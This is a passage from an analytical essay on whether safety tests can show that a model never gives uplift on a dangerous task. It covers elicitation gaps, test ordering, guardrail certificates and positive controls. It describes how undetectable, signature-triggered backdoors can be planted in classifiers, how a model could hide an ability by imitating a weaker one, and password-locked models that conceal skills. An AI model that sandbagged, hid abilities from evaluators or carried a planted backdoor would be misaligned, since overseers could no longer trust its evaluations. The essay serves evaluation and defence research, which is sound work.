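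M is much more like the 100,000 lines of code than like the backup. A developer could more plausibly claim perfection for something simple placed in front of M, such as a short program that admits only approved accounts. If M gave harmful help on one request in 1,000 and the program had a 1% chance of containing any fault, the same product would apply to requests from people without approval. The product wouldn't cover an approved user who misuses M, or someone who borrows an approved account.

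Bertolino and Strigini think a high probability of perfection is plausible when a program does something very simple, or when engineers have proved that it cannot fail in one specific way. Otherwise an assessor could look at how many similar programs from the same company turned out to have no faults. The equivalent for M would be a series of similar models that had never given usable instructions for T in years of heavy use. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that even a good record wouldn't prove perfection, because a program that has never failed may still contain a fault. They also doubt that experts can judge such probabilities well, since an expert on critical software sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates. Rushby (2014) therefore proposes experiments to test whether confidence that software has no faults leads to sound predictions about its failures.

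Testing can't easily make up for low confidence at the start. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, as described by Ladkin (2005), shows that to be confident after feasible testing that software fails less than once in a million hours, an engineer has to be about as confident of that before testing begins. The last row of the table has the same problem, since 999 trials can't distinguish "never" from one failure in 100,000.

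Developers with a good argument that their software is perfect should still run realistic tests, because the argument doesn't show how badly the software would behave if the argument were wrong. The makers of the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance software developed it to very high standards, but it contained a fault that was certain to destroy the mission. Bertolino and Strigini note that a single realistic test would have exposed the fault.

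## The view that testing cannot support a claim of never

The Ariane engineers could have run a realistic test because they knew how the rocket would fly, but nobody knows how people will use M in the years after its release. Some researchers therefore think that no number of clean results can support the claim that M never gives uplift on T. Testers measure what they can get out of a model, and somebody else may later get more.

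### Why tests give only lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that testers can put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. Completing a task shows that the model can do at least that much, but a model that fails may have been given the wrong tools or too little further training. Testers have no principled way to tell whether a better attempt would have succeeded.

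Their main example comes from cybersecurity. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

Newer models show similar jumps on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning after each move, and the other summarised long histories instead of deleting the oldest parts. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but the organisation that runs the benchmark later saw the same pattern with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares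 two harnesses, meaning the software that connects a model to a test:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

A tester who used the standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that could score 98%. Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which similarly found that on some tasks the elicitation method made much more difference than the model version.

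The number of people who try also grows after release. Suppose a day's work on M gives someone a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a way to get real help with T. Twenty testers working for fifty days have about a 1% chance of finding one. If a million users then spend a day each, about ten of them will find one. Users' chances also improve as other people publish new tools and methods.

Users can even supply abilities that M lacked during the tests. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model can learn from material in the conversation, so one that narrowly fails every component of a task might succeed once a user gives it the right documents.

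The benchmark examples are weaker evidence than they look. ARC Prize uses a plain harness so that it can compare models from different companies, while OpenAI's two settings were already switched on in its own products, so the testers worked under worse conditions than ordinary users. The first GPT-4 Turbo figure also came from a general benchmark, not from an all-out attempt to get the most from one model. Better evidence for the lower-bound argument would be a case where well-equipped testers tried as hard as they could and later users still did far better.

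*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends something closer to an all-out attempt. It argues that testers need large samples only to measure average performance, and should study a few difficult tasks closely to find the upper bound of what AI agents can achieve. But the best performance anyone has found is still a lower bound on what the model can do.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) states the argument mathematically. Suppose a model can tell apart every pair of inputs that its evaluator can, and some that the evaluator can't. It can then ignore the extra differences and answer as a weaker model would. If it copies the weaker model exactly, an evaluator who sees only its behaviour can't detect the hidden ability, whatever prompts they use. The proof shows that a model could hide an ability this way, but it doesn't show that any particular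 model does.

### A planted flaw that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that some flaws can escape any feasible amount of testing. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications, and the company secretly plants a flaw. Anyone with the secret key can then get an application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

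They proved that, if one-way functions exist, a dishonest trainer can plant such a flaw whatever the training procedure, and a tester who can only send inputs and read the answers cannot find it without an astronomical amount of computing. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography relies on them.

The proof uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An input triggers the flaw only if it carries a valid signature, so a tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find such an input. The flawed classifier gives the same answers as one without the flaw on every input that testers can feasibly find. A million clean results would therefore provide essentially no evidence that the flaw is absent.

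This refutes the general idea that enough testing from the outside will reveal any flaw. It doesn't show that ordinary models contain flaws of this kind, because the theorem applies only when a trainer plants the flaw on purpose and keeps a key. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that anyone can potentially exploit a natural weakness, whereas only people with the key can exploit a planted one. Their proofs also concern classifiers, not models that write text.

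Someone who can read the classifier's code might notice the signature check, but they still couldn't produce an input that triggers it. In a second result, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even complete access to the network doesn't reveal the flaw. This proof covers only certain simple networks and relies on different cryptographic assumptions.

If M's developer trained it honestly, the theorem gives little reason to doubt the claim about novices. It matters more to a company that buys a model, or the classifier that guards one, from a supplier it doesn't trust. The buyer could ask the supplier to prove that it followed the agreed training procedure and generated its random numbers honestly. Training the model a little further is less reliable, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that a planted flaw can survive it.

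### What could replace a clean result

Barnett and Thiergart admit that they have no adequate alternative to testing. They recommend partial measures, including better security, monitoring, and audits by outsiders who have the same access as the developer. Other researchers have tried to find stronger evidence by looking inside models or proving things about them.

Testers can examine a model's internal states with a probe, a small program that reads information from them. This avoids some of the problems with prompts, but it has limits too. Mahran points out that if a probe gives the same reading for two different states, the matching readings don't show that the model treats those states alike. A probe that finds no sign of an ability therefore has the same weakness as a test in which the model fails.

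Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, offer a proof about training instead. They propose a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and is never rewarded in training for what happens after it answers. To be dangerous, the system would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few of the systems training could produce would do this, and prove that, if so, training is unlikely to produce one.

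The proof wouldn't support the claim about M, because it excludes honest mistakes and people who misuse an honest system. It also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would infer from the training data, which may not mention the relevant hazard.

A developer can also make a weaker claim, such as "Twenty specialists worked for fifty days and found no usable help with T," which stays true whatever later users discover. Or it can limit who can use M, which narrows the access condition a. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) opposes leaving the whole duty to the model's provider, but concedes that restricting access is a rational hedge when a provider can't put a limit on what others will elicit.

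### A certificate for guardrail classifiers

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a precise specification. Even writing the specification is hard for a language model, because nobody has a precise definition of a harmful prompt. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this problem for guardrail classifiers, which read prompts and block the harmful ones.

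They trained three such classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to recognise toxic text. Each classifier works in two steps. A large network turns the prompt into a list of numbers x, and a final layer turns x into a score between 0 and 1:

**score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)**

Here w and b are fixed numbers that the classifier learned, and σ is a function that increases whenever its input does. The classifier blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold. Kezins and colleagues verify only this final layer.

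They ran 10,000 known toxic prompts through each network and drew a box around the resulting points. Because σ is increasing, the lowest score in a box is at one of its corners, so a single calculation covers every point inside. Suppose w = (2, −1), b = 0, x₁ lies between 1 and 3, and x₂ lies between 0 and 1. The lowest score is σ(2 × 1 − 1 × 1) = σ(1), about 0.73. Every point in the box therefore passes a threshold of 0.48, but the box fails at 0.80 because its lowest score is below that threshold.

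Every box failed for all three classifiers. Each classifier gave some of the known toxic prompts scores of 0.07 or lower, well below its threshold, so a single box around all 10,000 points was bound to fail. Running the classifier on the prompts would have been enough to find those errors.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell curves to the points and calculated the share of the fitted distribution that scores above a threshold, which they call the certified coverage. They used two thresholds: one that balances missed toxic prompts against false alarms, and a more cautious one, low enough to catch all 100 toxic prompts in a small test set. The last column, calculated from their reported precision, gives the number of false alarms among 100 harmless prompts.

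| Classifier | Coverage, balanced threshold | Coverage, cautious threshold | False alarms, balanced and cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% | 25 and 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% | 3 and 3 |
| BERT | 55% | 100% | 6 and 59 |

Llama's two thresholds are the same. BERT's coverage changes so much because the average score under its fitted curve is barely above the balanced threshold. The cautious threshold raises coverage to 100%, but BERT then blocks more than half of the harmless prompts.

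Even with the 100% result, BERT would let through some of the 10,000 toxic prompts used to fit the curve, because they scored below the cautious threshold. The certificate describes the fitted curve, which doesn't reflect these exceptions. Similarly, for Llama, a single box around the known prompts contained only 23% of new toxic prompts from the same dataset, so even a perfect certificate for that box would not have covered most of them.

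A developer who wanted such a certificate for T would need a good sample of the requests people will make for T, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Kezins and colleagues say that kinds of harm missing from the sample get no certificate. The certificate also doesn't cover the first step, in which the network might represent an unusual request for T as something harmless. Even a classifier that blocked every request for T wouldn't rule out uplift.

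### Giving testers an advantage over later users

Barnett and Thiergart allow for an exception that fits the claim about M. To assess misuse, testers need to be better at getting help from M than the people who would misuse it, but they don't need to know everything M could do. The developer can give them a version that doesn't refuse, let them train it further on T, and pay experts to work with it. If the testers still get no useful help with T, a novice with the released version probably won't either.

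The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the European Union's code for the most capable general-purpose models, includes part of this idea. Its glossary defines elicitation as work that helps measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". For most purposes, it also counts the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model the company must assess.

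This advantage lasts only while attackers lack the same access. If someone steals or publishes M's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, attackers can remove its refusals and train it further. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not governments, and that AI companies' security is far from adequate against governments. Novices are amateurs, but they can follow instructions that an expert publishes. Testers therefore have to do better than the best method a novice could copy, and repeat the work as public methods improve.

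Further training also requires examples of the task. Experts can write the examples if people already know how to do T, but not if M might discover a way to do it that no human knows.

Developers can add a safety margin by treating a model as dangerous well before it reaches the level that worries them. Barnett and Thiergart recommend such conservative limits, but it is hard to tell from the examples above how large the margin should be, because the effect of better elicitation varied widely. It multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's score by 14 and GPT-5.6 Sol's by about 3, while the factor for GPT-6 Astra ranged from 1.6 to 5.6 depending on the reasoning effort. A margin makes more sense after testers have used the best methods available, because the gap between the measured score and what the model can do is then probably smaller.

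With these precautions, the lower-bound argument is much weaker against a claim about novices with specified access than against the claim that "M cannot do T, whatever anyone tries", which no test can establish.

### How much certainty a decision needs

A developer deciding whether to release M may not need a claim of "never". Kaur accepts many criticisms of safety benchmarks but compares the benchmarks to early drug trials, in which doctors took the absence of side effects in a few patients as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, medicine kept using trials, and researchers learned to calculate how large a trial has to be to support a given claim. If a regulator can accept a small risk of uplift, a numerical bound on that risk from clean results may be enough.

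But such a bound assumes that the conditions stay the same. If the first testers of GPT-4 Turbo had tried 100 software flaws and seen five successes, their 95% interval would have been about 2% to 11%. The same model later reached 71% because the other team had changed how it worked. A developer can use a bound for the access conditions tested, but has to test again when they change.

Proofs also depend on untested assumptions. Kezins and colleagues assume that their bell curves describe toxic prompts, and Bengio and colleagues assume that dangerous systems are rare among those that training could produce. Checking the first assumption requires more testing, because someone has to collect new prompts and see where they fall.

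## Which tests to run first

A developer with a release date can't run every test, and people who hold the five views would order the tests differently. Someone searching for the worst case wants to find a failure as early as possible. Someone who looks for severe tests or counts clean results wants each pass to provide as much evidence as possible. A developer who works through the doubts in a safety case, or who thinks testing can never support a claim of "never", has more reason to start with the flaws that would do the most harm.

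### Finding a failure early

Suppose test X has a 30% chance of refuting the claim about M and takes 10 days, while test Y has a 10% chance and takes 2 days. Testing stops once a test refutes the claim. A tester who starts with X spends 10 days on it and has a 70% chance of needing Y as well, for an average of 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 11.4 days. Starting with Y takes an average of 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11.0 days. Y should therefore come first, even though X is three times as likely to refute the claim.

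*Pandora's Regret* (2026), a paper on scoring forecasts that guide a search, makes the same comparison for any two tests. If test k has a chance p_k of ending the search and costs c_k, running k before j costs c_k + (1 − p_k)c_j on average. The opposite order costs c_j + (1 − p_j)c_k. Both sums contain c_k + c_j, so running k first is cheaper when p_k × c_j is larger than p_j × c_k, which means

**p_k / c_k > p_j / c_j**

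The tester should therefore run tests in order of their chance of failure per day, highest first. Here that is 5% for Y and 3% for X. The rule also works for longer lists if the tests are independent. Swapping two neighbouring tests doesn't change the time taken by the tests before them or the chance of reaching the tests after them, so swapping any neighbouring pair that breaks the rule improves the list. According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), researchers in several fields found this rule independently in the 1960s.

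For a new model, the chances that each test will refute the claim are mostly guesses, but a wrong guess loses little time when two tests are close. If Y's true chance were 5% instead of 10%, X should come first, but a tester who started with Y would lose only a tenth of a day on average.

A bigger difficulty is that some tests have to come before others. For example, a tester should check the scorer before relying on its verdicts. Finding the best order under many such constraints can be very hard. The rule also assumes that tests run one at a time. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews versions of the problem in which testers run several tests as a batch for a fixed cost plus a cost per test.

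Software engineers have tried out many ordering rules, because large programs can have thousands of tests that developers rerun after each change. They call the problem test-case prioritisation. A common score for an order, defined in *Empirically Evaluating the Use of Bytecode for Diversity-Based Test Case Prioritisation* (2025), is the average percentage of faults detected:

**APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TF_m)/(nm) + 1/(2n)**

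Here n is the number of tests, m is the number of faults, and TF_i is the position of the first test that finds fault i. With ten tests and two faults, an order that finds the faults at positions 1 and 4 scores 0.80, and one that finds them at positions 9 and 10 scores 0.10.

*Revisiting Test-Case Prioritization on Long-Running Test Suites* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 59 methods of ordering tests on 57,437 test-suite runs from ten large open-source projects. The runs took 6.5 hours on average. The best methods ran quick tests that had recently failed first, and beat methods based on machine learning. This is roughly the same as ranking tests by their chance of failing divided by their running time, with a recent failure standing in for a high chance of failing again. The study's main score takes running time into account, which helps methods that favour quick tests.

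*DANTE* (Reale, Di Nitto and colleagues) reports better results than these simple rules on nine of the ten projects. Its method estimates how long each test's failures tend to persist and checks how closely the test's text matches the code that just changed.

These methods rely on a long record of failures. In the data from Cheng and colleagues, more than half of the runs contained at least one failing test. M's developer has no such record for dangerous tasks. The nearest substitute is to start with tests that earlier versions of M failed, but this doesn't help order the tests that every version has passed.

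### Getting the most evidence from a pass

A developer who expects M to pass may care more about how much evidence a pass will provide. The table compares three tests by their discrimination. It uses the invented rates from Kaur's illustration and adds invented costs. Experts run the campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, and a program runs the campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. The second column gives the attack success rate that a red team would report after testing equal numbers of safe and unsafe models.

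| Test | Models broken | Bits from a clean result | Days | Bits per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 520 prompts | 32% | 0.38 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Expert campaign | 50% | 3.17 | 20 | 0.16 |
| Automated campaign | 88% | 0.58 | 5 | 0.12 |

The automated campaign has the highest attack success rate, the expert campaign provides the most bits, and the benchmark provides the most bits per day. The rankings below first place also differ.

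The benchmark's lead depends on the harm rate. If the unsafe model fails on one prompt in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, a clean benchmark provides 0.04 bits per day and drops to last place. The benchmark falls behind the expert campaign once the harm rate is below about one in 2,400. These rankings assume the campaigns still break the same share of unsafe models, although rarer failures would probably be harder for them to find too.

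Ranking by bits per day can also waste a fixed budget. With 20 days left, a developer who starts with the benchmark won't have time for the expert campaign. One benchmark and three independent automated campaigns would provide about 2.1 bits, compared with 3.2 from the expert campaign alone. With 21 days, the developer could run both the benchmark and the expert campaign, for about 3.5 bits.

A test may also fail to distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. The automated campaign would break a safe model 85% of the time, and breaking M would raise the odds that it is unsafe by only 6%, so most developers who ran the campaign would learn almost nothing from five days of testing.

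Researchers who want cheaper benchmarks also choose tests for their information, but they usually want to estimate a model's average ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes a method that updates its estimate of a model's ability after each answer and then picks the question with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how much one more answer would narrow the estimate. In the model it uses,

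**information = a² × p(1 − p)**

where p is the chance of a correct answer and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The most informative questions are those that the model has a 50% chance of getting right. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites a method of this kind that cut the number of questions by up to 90%. It cautions that such methods usually need questions that somebody has already calibrated on other models, which may not exist for safety-critical tasks.

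This kind of selection would work badly for the claim about M. If M had a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a prompt, p(1 − p) would be about 0.0001, which is 1/2,500 of the maximum of 0.25. The method would leave that prompt until last, even though the tester is looking for just such a failure. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) goes further and discards prompts on which the models barely differ. This makes sense for comparing average safety scores, but it can remove prompts that no model has failed yet but a future model might.

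Adaptive selection also makes models harder to compare, because each one takes a different test. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) therefore recommends keeping a complete log of the items each model received.

### Guarding against the worst harm

Ranking tests by chance of failure or by bits ignores how bad a flaw would be. Suppose two tests cost the same, and each is certain to find its flaw if it exists and let the developer fix it. One looks for a flaw that has a 30% chance of existing and would do 10 units of harm. The other looks for a flaw that has a 1% chance of existing and would do 1,000 units. The first test prevents 3 units of harm on average and the second prevents 10, so the second should come first, even though its flaw is less likely.

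Decision theorists use a more general measure, the value of information, which is how much a test lowers the expected loss from the decision that follows it. Suppose M has a 5% chance of being unsafe, releasing an unsafe M would cause a loss of 100 units, and withholding a safe M would cause a loss of 10 units. Without more tests, the developer should release M, because the expected loss is 5 units from releasing it and 9.5 from withholding it.

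If the expert campaign breaks M, the chance that M is unsafe rises to 32% and the developer should withhold it. If it doesn't break M, the chance falls to 0.6% and the developer should release it. Running the campaign lowers the expected loss from 5 units to 1.45, so it is worth 3.55 units minus the cost of 20 days of testing.

The automated campaign is worth nothing here, even though a clean result yields 0.58 bits, because the developer would release M whatever the result. A failure raises the chance that M is unsafe to 5.3% and a clean result lowers it to 3.4%, but the developer should withhold M only if the chance is above 9.1%.

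### Multiplying scores for risk

Few developers can quantify the harm from a flaw. Engineers often use scores instead, in a procedure called failure mode and effects analysis. A team lists the ways a process could fail and scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it will probably happen) and detection, where 10 means that existing checks will almost certainly miss it. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. A developer could score the flaw that each candidate test is meant to find and first run the test for the flaw with the highest number.

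The scores are ordinal, so they show an order but not distances. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), a study of the method in two English hospitals, calls this multiplication mathematically flawed. For example, raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 to the product when the other two scores are both 8, but raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 24 when they are 3 and 8.

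The product can also rank a catastrophic flaw below a minor one. A flaw in M with scores of 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection gets 100, while one with scores of 4, 6 and 5 gets 120. If each point stood for a factor of ten, the first flaw would be 100 times as serious. On such a scale, engineers should add the scores, which gives 17 and 15 and ranks the flaws correctly. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) notes that the international standard for the method has included a sum for logarithmic scales since 2018. Sums produce more ties because they can take only 28 values, while products can take 120.

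A joint handbook from carmakers' associations in the United States and Germany replaced the product of the three scores with a table indexed by all three, so that low scores on the other two can't cancel out a high severity score, as Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator* explains.

Better arithmetic doesn't help if the scores are wrong. Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, compared expert estimates with records from a radiotherapy clinic that checks each treatment plan twice. The first check caught eight dose calculation errors in 2,358 plans, and the second caught two more. If both checks are equally good, each catches about 75% of the errors that reach it, and about 11 plans had errors, or 0.5%. That is about three times the published expert consensus of 0.15%. The 0.5% figure is based on only ten recorded errors from one clinic.

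### Testing the rules on an AI agent

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) compared rules for allocating tests by the likelihood and harm of failure. It used 824 recorded trials in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, handled 70 airline customer service scenarios. Each scenario had an impact score, from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an irreversible action. The table gives the impact-weighted failures that each rule found, as a share of the highest total possible with the same number of trials.

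| Rule for choosing the next scenario | 50 trials | 300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Each scenario equally often | 24.9% | 37.0% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 70.4% |
| Highest impact × failure rate so far | 82.1% | 82.5% |
| Thompson sampling with impact and scenario features | 86.1% | 90.1% |

Thompson sampling, which *CART* also uses, here draws a failure rate at random for each scenario, multiplies it by the scenario's impact, and picks the scenario with the highest product. The version in the table also learns which features of a scenario, such as a payment, are associated with failure. Learning these features helped only in about the first 100 trials, when there was little evidence on individual scenarios. At 50 trials, the much simpler rule in the third row did nearly as well.

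The experiment is weak evidence about rare failures because GPT-4o failed often. Testing every scenario equally found about 22 failures in 50 trials, so even this rule would usually find a first failure within a few trials. The best rule found about 44 failures, but that total includes repeated failures on the same scenario, which help to estimate a failure rate but add little once a claim of "never" has been refuted. If M fails once in 10,000 trials, a rule that learns from failures will have none to learn from for most of the budget.

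The impact scores have the same weakness as risk priority numbers. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury chose to count an irreversible mistake five times as much as a failed lookup, and different scores could change the ranking. They warn that poorly chosen scores could steer tests away from important scenarios.

### When tests overlap

The chance-over-cost rule can misrank tests that look for the same flaw. Suppose M has a one in three chance of having a flaw, and test A would find that flaw 90% of the time. Test B is a rewording of A with the same success rate. At the start, A and B each have a 30% chance of finding a failure. An unrelated test C has a 10% chance, and all three cost the same. A fixed ranking would run them in the order A, B, C.

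If A doesn't find the flaw, the chance that M has it falls to about 5%, and the chance that B will find it falls to about 4%, so C should now come before B. If B misses the flaw whenever A does, running B after A has found nothing is pointless.

Finding the order that takes the least effort on average is much harder when tests overlap than when they are independent. Twenty tests have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, and Ünlüyurt reports that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. A practical method keeps the average effort within four times the minimum. After each clean result, most testers will probably re-estimate the chance that each remaining test will refute the claim. They can work out these estimates before testing starts, because they will reach the next test only if every earlier one was clean.

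To re-estimate the chances, testers need to know which tests overlap. *Dynamic Test Case Prioritization in Industrial Test Result Datasets* (2024) proposes using past results to record how often each pair of tests failed or passed together, then reordering the remaining tests after every new result. M's developer could do the same with results from earlier models. Two prompts that look different but always fail on the same models probably test for the same flaw.

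A simpler approach is to run the most dissimilar tests first. In *Test Case Prioritization Using Test Similarities* (2018), orders chosen this way beat random orders in roughly 76% to 99% of comparisons (effect sizes of 0.76 to 0.99). *Optimizing Metamorphic Testing* (2024) compared how programs behaved during different tests and put dissimilar tests first. The resulting APFD scores were between 0.87 and 0.97, on average 15% better than for random orders. Both results come from ordinary software. It is easier to measure whether two software tests exercise the same code than whether two prompts expose the same flaw in M.

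### Keeping time for tests nobody has listed

Even a perfect ranking misses flaws if the list being ranked is poor. Shebl and colleagues asked two hospital teams to list everything that could go wrong when staff gave patients two antibiotics, then compared the lists with 22 incidents that the hospitals had recorded. Nine of the incidents were of types that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were missed doses, an ordinary kind of mistake.

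A developer should therefore keep part of the budget for people who haven't seen the list. Choosing some tests at random, as in a few of the rules from the airline experiment, doesn't replace this, because those tests still come from the list.

How much time to keep for open-ended testing is a matter of judgement. Nobody can estimate the chance that a particular unlisted test will fail, but a developer can check how often open-ended testing of earlier models found a new kind of problem. If that happened once in every 100 days of work, each day has about a 1% chance of finding one, and the developer can use that figure to rank open-ended testing against the listed tests. The rate will probably fall as the problems that are easy to find run out.

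### When to stop

Someone testing the claim that M never produces usable instructions for T can stop once they have reproduced one such output, but someone testing the uplift claim still has to run a trial with people. If no test refutes the claim, the chance-over-cost rule determines the order of the remaining tests but not when to stop.

Sequential tests stop at limits set in advance, and the value of information can help set those limits. Testing should stop when every remaining test, or combination of tests, would cost more than the information it would provide is worth.

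In the earlier example, M had a 0.6% chance of being unsafe after an expert campaign failed to break it. If a second, independent campaign broke M, that chance would return to its original 5%. The developer should withhold M only if the chance is above 9.1%, so the second campaign couldn't change the decision and would be worth nothing. If releasing an unsafe M would do 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the limit would be 1%, and the second campaign would be worth about 4.2 units.

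Maji and Ghose Chowdhury suggest a more direct sign. Late in their experiment, the adaptive rules assigned more and more trials to scenarios that never failed, because they had used up the others. They argue that testing beyond that point adds confidence but reveals nothing new. This sign works only for a fixed collection of tests. They also note that a scenario with few trials should be treated as unexamined rather than safe.

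### An order for the tests of M

The table ranks seven tests of the claim that M gives novices at most five points of uplift on T. The developer argues that M can't help with stage three, the hardest stage. The chances and costs are invented. A "problem" includes a fault in the evidence as well as a sign of uplift.

| Order | Test | Chance of finding a problem | Days | Chance per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
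| 1 | Experts re-mark a sample of scored answers | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | Benchmark of 520 prompts | 3% | 1 | 3% |
| 3 | Experts use tools and a version that doesn't refuse to work on stage three | 30% | 20 | 1.5% |
| 4 | Experts look for a way to finish T without stage three | 12% | 10 | 1.2% |
| 5 | People who haven't seen this list test whatever they like | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 6 | Novices attempt stage three with and without M | 20% | 40 | 0.5% |
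| 7 | Novices attempt the whole of T with and without M, in a randomised trial | 15% | 100 | 0.15% |

Re-marking comes first because it takes little effort and the benchmark depends on the scorer. The third and fourth tests would swap places if the work on stage three took 26 days instead of 20. If that work turns up nothing, the developer should lower the estimate for the novices' attempt at stage three, since novices will rarely get more out of M than experts do.

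A developer worried mainly about severe harm might start with the experts' work on stage three, because it also covers what could happen if somebody removed M's refusals. One who wants evidence for the uplift claim would move the randomised trial up, because no other test measures uplift on all of T. A reasonable compromise is to follow the table while a cheap test is still likely to refute the claim, then choose the remaining tests for the evidence a pass would provide. In any case, the developer should start recruiting for the trial on the first day, since the other tests can run during recruitment.

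An experiment on models with known flaws could settle much of the disagreement about ranking. One team would plant flaws of different rarity and severity in some copies of a model and leave other copies alone. A second team, without knowing the flaws, would write a pool of candidate tests and estimate the chance, cost and discrimination of each. The researchers would run every test on every copy several times. They could then replay the recorded results under each ranking rule with the same budget, as Maji and Ghose Chowdhury did with the airline trials.

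For each rule, they would measure the average cost of finding the first real flaw, the harm from flawed copies that passed, and the number of sound copies that failed. Chance over cost should do best on the first measure if the second team's estimates are reasonably accurate. It matters more whether this rule lets more harmful flaws through than ranking by bits per day or by value of information. If it doesn't, developers can use the simplest rule. The planted flaws would have to include some that none of the listed tests could find, so that the experiment also shows how much of the budget to keep for unlisted tests.

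## Whether the test would have caught the failure

Planted flaws could also help settle what a pass means. All five views accept that a pass by M is worth little if an unsafe model would have passed too, but they disagree about whether anyone can measure how often that would happen. People who count clean results need to know q1, the chance that a test elicits harm from an unsafe model, because it largely determines how many bits of evidence a pass provides. People who want severe tests need it for much the same reason. Those who think no test can support "never" reply that researchers can measure q1 only for flaws they know how to plant.

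### Measuring a detection rate

With positive controls, testers can estimate q1 and q0 in four steps:

1. One team plants a flaw or a hidden ability in some copies of a model and leaves other copies alone.
2. The same team checks that the planted flaw works.
3. A second team, which doesn't know which copies are which, runs the test exactly as it would on M and records a verdict for each copy.
4. The first team reveals the answers. The share of flawed copies that the testers caught estimates q1, and the share of sound copies that they flagged estimates q0.

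For the claim about M, the planted ability could be skill at a harmless task that resembles stage three of T.

Suppose the testers catch 18 of 20 flawed copies. The estimate of q1 is 0.90, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.99. If q0 is 0.1, a clean campaign provides 3.2 bits of evidence when q1 is 0.90 and only 1.5 bits when it is 0.68. So a clean campaign might cut the odds that M is unsafe by a factor of nine or by a factor of less than three. If the testers caught 90 of 100 copies instead, the lower end of the interval would rise to 0.82, where a clean campaign would provide 2.4 bits.

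Uncertainty about q0 matters less when M passes. Two false alarms among 20 sound copies give an interval of about 0.01 to 0.32, and even at 0.32 a pass would provide 2.8 bits of evidence if q1 were 0.90. A developer who expects M to pass and can run only a few controls should therefore plant flaws in most of them. But if the campaign breaks M, q0 matters a great deal. The odds that M is unsafe rise by a factor of nine if q0 is 0.1, but by a factor of less than three if it is 0.32.

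According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models with known flaws, but almost none publish how often their tests catch those flaws. Without those rates, readers can't tell how much evidence of safety a clean result provides.

The controls can be faulty. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of a program that looks for defects in scientific code, results and data, found that some of the supposedly clean items had real defects, such as a unit label that contradicted the documentation. The paper warns that a false-alarm rate can then reflect mistakes made by the people who built the test. A flag also shouldn't automatically count as a detection. In one of the study's runs, the program flagged 9 of 110 defective items but described the actual fault in only 5 to 7 of them.

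### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to plant a hidden ability in a model, by training it to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers could measure the full ability by using the password, so they knew how much there was to find when they tried to recover it through further training without the password.

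On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem could also unlock others, including some locked with a different password. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise good answers, training by trial and error still often worked.

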